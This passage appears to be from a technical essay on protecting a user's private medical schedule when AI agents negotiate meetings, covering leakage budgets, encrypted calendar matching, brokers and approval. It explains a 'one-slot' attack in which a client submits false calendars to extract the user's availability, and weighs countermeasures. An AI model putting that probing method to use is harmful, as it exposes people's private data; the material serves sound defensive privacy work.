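Xie and Li prove that the recorded charges never exceed the budget. This held in all 22,585 runs because the program refuses any message that would go over. Dana also needs the charges to be at least as large as what the client learns, and Xie and Li say they have no proof of this. When they tested it with two stronger models, the charge was high enough for 92.1% of messages, compared with 96.6% for the models that had set the charges. An additional margin and a second check raised the 92.1% to 95.3%.

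These results are still for particular attackers, none of which had the knowledge of someone who has worked with the principal for two years. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the secret to a list of possibilities and calculating exactly what an attacker should believe about each one. This is rarely possible for an agent's mail.

OCELOT's measure is also a poor fit for Dana's secret. By default, it treats all values of a secret as equally likely, so a yes-or-no secret contains at most 1 bit. A message stating outright that Dana is in treatment would use 1 bit of the budget, or 2 if the recipient is only partly trusted. Xie and Li's comparisons use a budget of 4, which would allow the statement, though a separate rule in OCELOT would remove it as unnecessary.

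The amount a ledger deducts for each answer can be backed by proof if the system also controls how the answer is generated, as in *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026). The paper derives the budget from the highest chance of a correct guess the user will accept. For a six-digit code, accepting a 34% chance allows a budget of 4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and accepting 0.1% allows only 0.006. But the median answer in one of the paper's tests used 10 nats. A cap of 16 nats kept most answers useful but was far too loose to protect the code.

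### Finding a slot without showing calendars

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without showing them to one another. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) lists two requirements, which are that the inputs stay hidden during the computation and that the result is correct. Two agents can find their common free time with a type of encryption that allows calculations on numbers nobody can read:

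1. The client's agent writes a 1 for each half-day when the client is free and a 0 for each one when it is busy. It encrypts the ten digits with its own key and sends them.
2. Dana's agent can't read the digits. Where Dana is busy, it replaces the digit with an encrypted 0. Where she is free, it keeps the digit but scrambles the encryption so that the client can't recognize it.
3. The client's agent decrypts the results. A 1 means that both are free.

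If the client is busy in a slot, the result is 0 whether or not Dana is free. The client therefore learns about her calendar only for the slots in which it claimed to be free. A longer protocol can return just one common slot, chosen at random.

*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) tested several protocols on small scheduling problems with eight time slots. One was secure only if fewer than half of the agents pooled their data, so it gave no privacy guarantee with just two agents.

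### The one-slot attack

Secure computation hides the inputs but still returns a correct result, which can reveal information about them. Suppose the client enters a false calendar in which only Tuesday morning is free. If the protocol returns Tuesday morning, Dana is free then, and if it returns nothing, she is busy. Ten such runs reveal her whole week. Two a week are enough to follow the treatment mornings, and one is enough to check the morning of a clinic closure. Dana's agent can't detect the false calendar because it arrives encrypted.

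Limiting the number of runs slows this attack. An honest client needs about one run for each meeting, so the agent could allow one a week. Over 12 weeks, a dishonest client could still test Tuesday six times and Friday six times. An ordinary half-day that is busy 60% of the time would have only a 4.7% chance of being busy in all six tests.

The protocol could also reject any calendar with fewer than, say, four free half-days, but the client can reach that minimum by adding half-days when it already knows Dana is busy, such as during her Monday team meeting. The result then depends only on Tuesday. Minimum group sizes for totals fail in a similar way.

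With a cryptographic commitment, the client fixes its calendar before the first run and can't change it later without Dana's agent noticing. This stops the client from entering ten different calendars in one week. But it doesn't show that the calendar is true, so the client could commit to a different false one every Monday. An honest client's calendar also changes during the week, so the agent would have to allow some updates.

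The protocol could also penalize false calendars by requiring the client to attend every meeting it arranges or pay to cancel. This would penalize tests that find Dana free, but a test that finds her busy arranges no meeting and so carries no penalty, and she is nearly always busy on her treatment mornings. Charging for failed runs would fix this, but honest clients would be charged too. If Dana is busy 70% of the time, an honest client with three free half-days has no slot in common with her 34% of the time.

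Changing what Dana's agent enters is more effective. If it enters only Wednesdays and Thursdays, as it could when offering slots directly, a client who tests Tuesday always sees her as busy. Secure computation then hides most of her availability on those two days from an honest client.

### Brokers and approval

A trusted broker, like the one in *MNC*, can do the same job with ordinary software by collecting both sides' free and busy times and returning one slot. The one-slot attack still works, but the broker can see the calendars, so it can detect a client that is free for only one half-day every week. But everybody has to trust the broker with their data. *Long-living Service for Cooperative Knowledge Use in Decentralized Data Stores* (2023) raises this concern about existing scheduling services, which mostly require users to deposit their calendars. A broker that serves many firms could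 infer more about Dana than any single client, so it should receive no titles and delete the calendars after each meeting.

Dana could instead approve messages herself. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the more an agent does on its own, the less of its work the user can observe. Even if she reads every message, she may not notice what it implies. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, recipients often inferred an attribute that the reply never named. A useful approval request would therefore show her the text and describe what the recipient is likely to conclude from it. It might tell her that the client has seen 14 blocked mornings and that refundable tickets would make a medical reason much more likely.

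Approval works best for rare cases, such as when OCELOT finds no version of a message that fits the budget. It provides no guarantee, and the delay it causes can itself reveal information.

### Choosing a safeguard

Noise is a good choice only if the recipient can use a slightly wrong answer. If the answer must be exact, it is better to make it independent of the secret, and private computation can then hide the remaining details. For free text, the level of protection is only an estimate.

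| Permitted information | Safeguard | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times | Offer the same fixed days every week, and find the slot by private computation or through a broker | Other days reveal nothing; an honest client learns little beyond the result | Fewer possible times; false calendars can still test the offered days |
| Places | Report one fixed wrong point, or a grid cell, for each place | Hides the building but not the part of town or repeated visits | Less accurate distances and arrival times |
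| Travel needs | Make the same request for everyone | That request reveals nothing about one person | Unneeded tickets and services |
| Totals for large groups | Differentially private noise with a budget for the whole relationship | Proved limit for each person, if the budget is small | Error that grows with the number of releases |
| Totals for small teams | Promise a fixed amount that doesn't depend on any one member | The total reveals nothing about absences while the team can deliver it | Unsold hours |
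| Offers and refusals | Decide by a rule that can't read the secret | The decision adds no information about the secret | More refusals and worse deals |
| Summaries and other free text | Estimated budget, with approval when no version fits | None proved against inference | Vaguer messages, delays and some blocked tasks |
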